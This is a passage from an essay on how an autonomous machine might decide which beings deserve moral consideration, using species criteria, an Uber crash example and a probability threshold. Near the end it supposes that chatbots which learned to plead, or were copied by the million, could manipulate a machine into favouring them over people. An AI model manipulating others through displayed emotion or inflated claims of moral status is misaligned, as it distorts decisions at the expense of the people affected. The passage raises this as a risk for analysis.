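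Membership of the human species is also comparatively easy to check, and doing so doesn't require a theory of consciousness. The criterion covers newborns, people in comas and people with severe disabilities, all of whom might fail a test of rationality or agency. People would still disagree about embryos and patients whose brains have stopped working, but far less than they would under any standard based on mental capacities.

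The disadvantage of limiting the category to humans is that it may exclude other beings whose interests matter. If octopuses can suffer, a machine with this category will never take their suffering into account for its own sake, however strong the evidence becomes. The same would be true of any future AI system that turned out to have interests. It is also odd for moral status to depend on being human. If we met intelligent beings from another planet who grieved for their children, hardly anyone would think it acceptable to kill them because they were not human.

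A fixed definition can't guarantee recognition either. Uber's software had a class for pedestrians, and nobody had argued that Herzberg, who was one, should be excluded from it. The sensors and software still never classified her as a pedestrian.

It would be possible to fix only one side of the boundary. Every human being would be in permanently, while other beings could be added as evidence came in. This keeps the protection against redefinition and allows the machine to learn about octopuses. But then the machine needs some way to decide how much evidence is enough, and there are costs on both sides. One simple standard is to give something consideration if

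p × harm of wrongly leaving it out > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly including it

where p is the probability that it matters. The same reasoning applies to braking. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping hard for nothing, a car should brake for anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a person. Uber's one-second delay put more weight on avoiding false alarms than this would allow.

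Such a low threshold seems right for an object in the road, but it is much harder to defend for chatbots, because anyone with enough computers can make more of them. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a moral patient. If we add up the chances, a million copies would count for as much as a thousand beings who certainly matter, and whoever ran the copies could demand that the machine put the copies' interests ahead of a village's. Concern can also be exploited without copying. Byrnes points out that if I care about your wellbeing, you can influence me through the emotions you show. Anything that had learned to plead could therefore manipulate a machine that recognised moral patients too easily.

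The kind of evidence should matter as well as the amount. If an octopus guards an injured arm and avoids the place where it was hurt, it did not learn to do so by reading about pain. A chatbot that complains of pain has learned from millions of descriptions of it, and would probably produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could train a language model on text with every mention of feelings removed and see whether it ever described having them.
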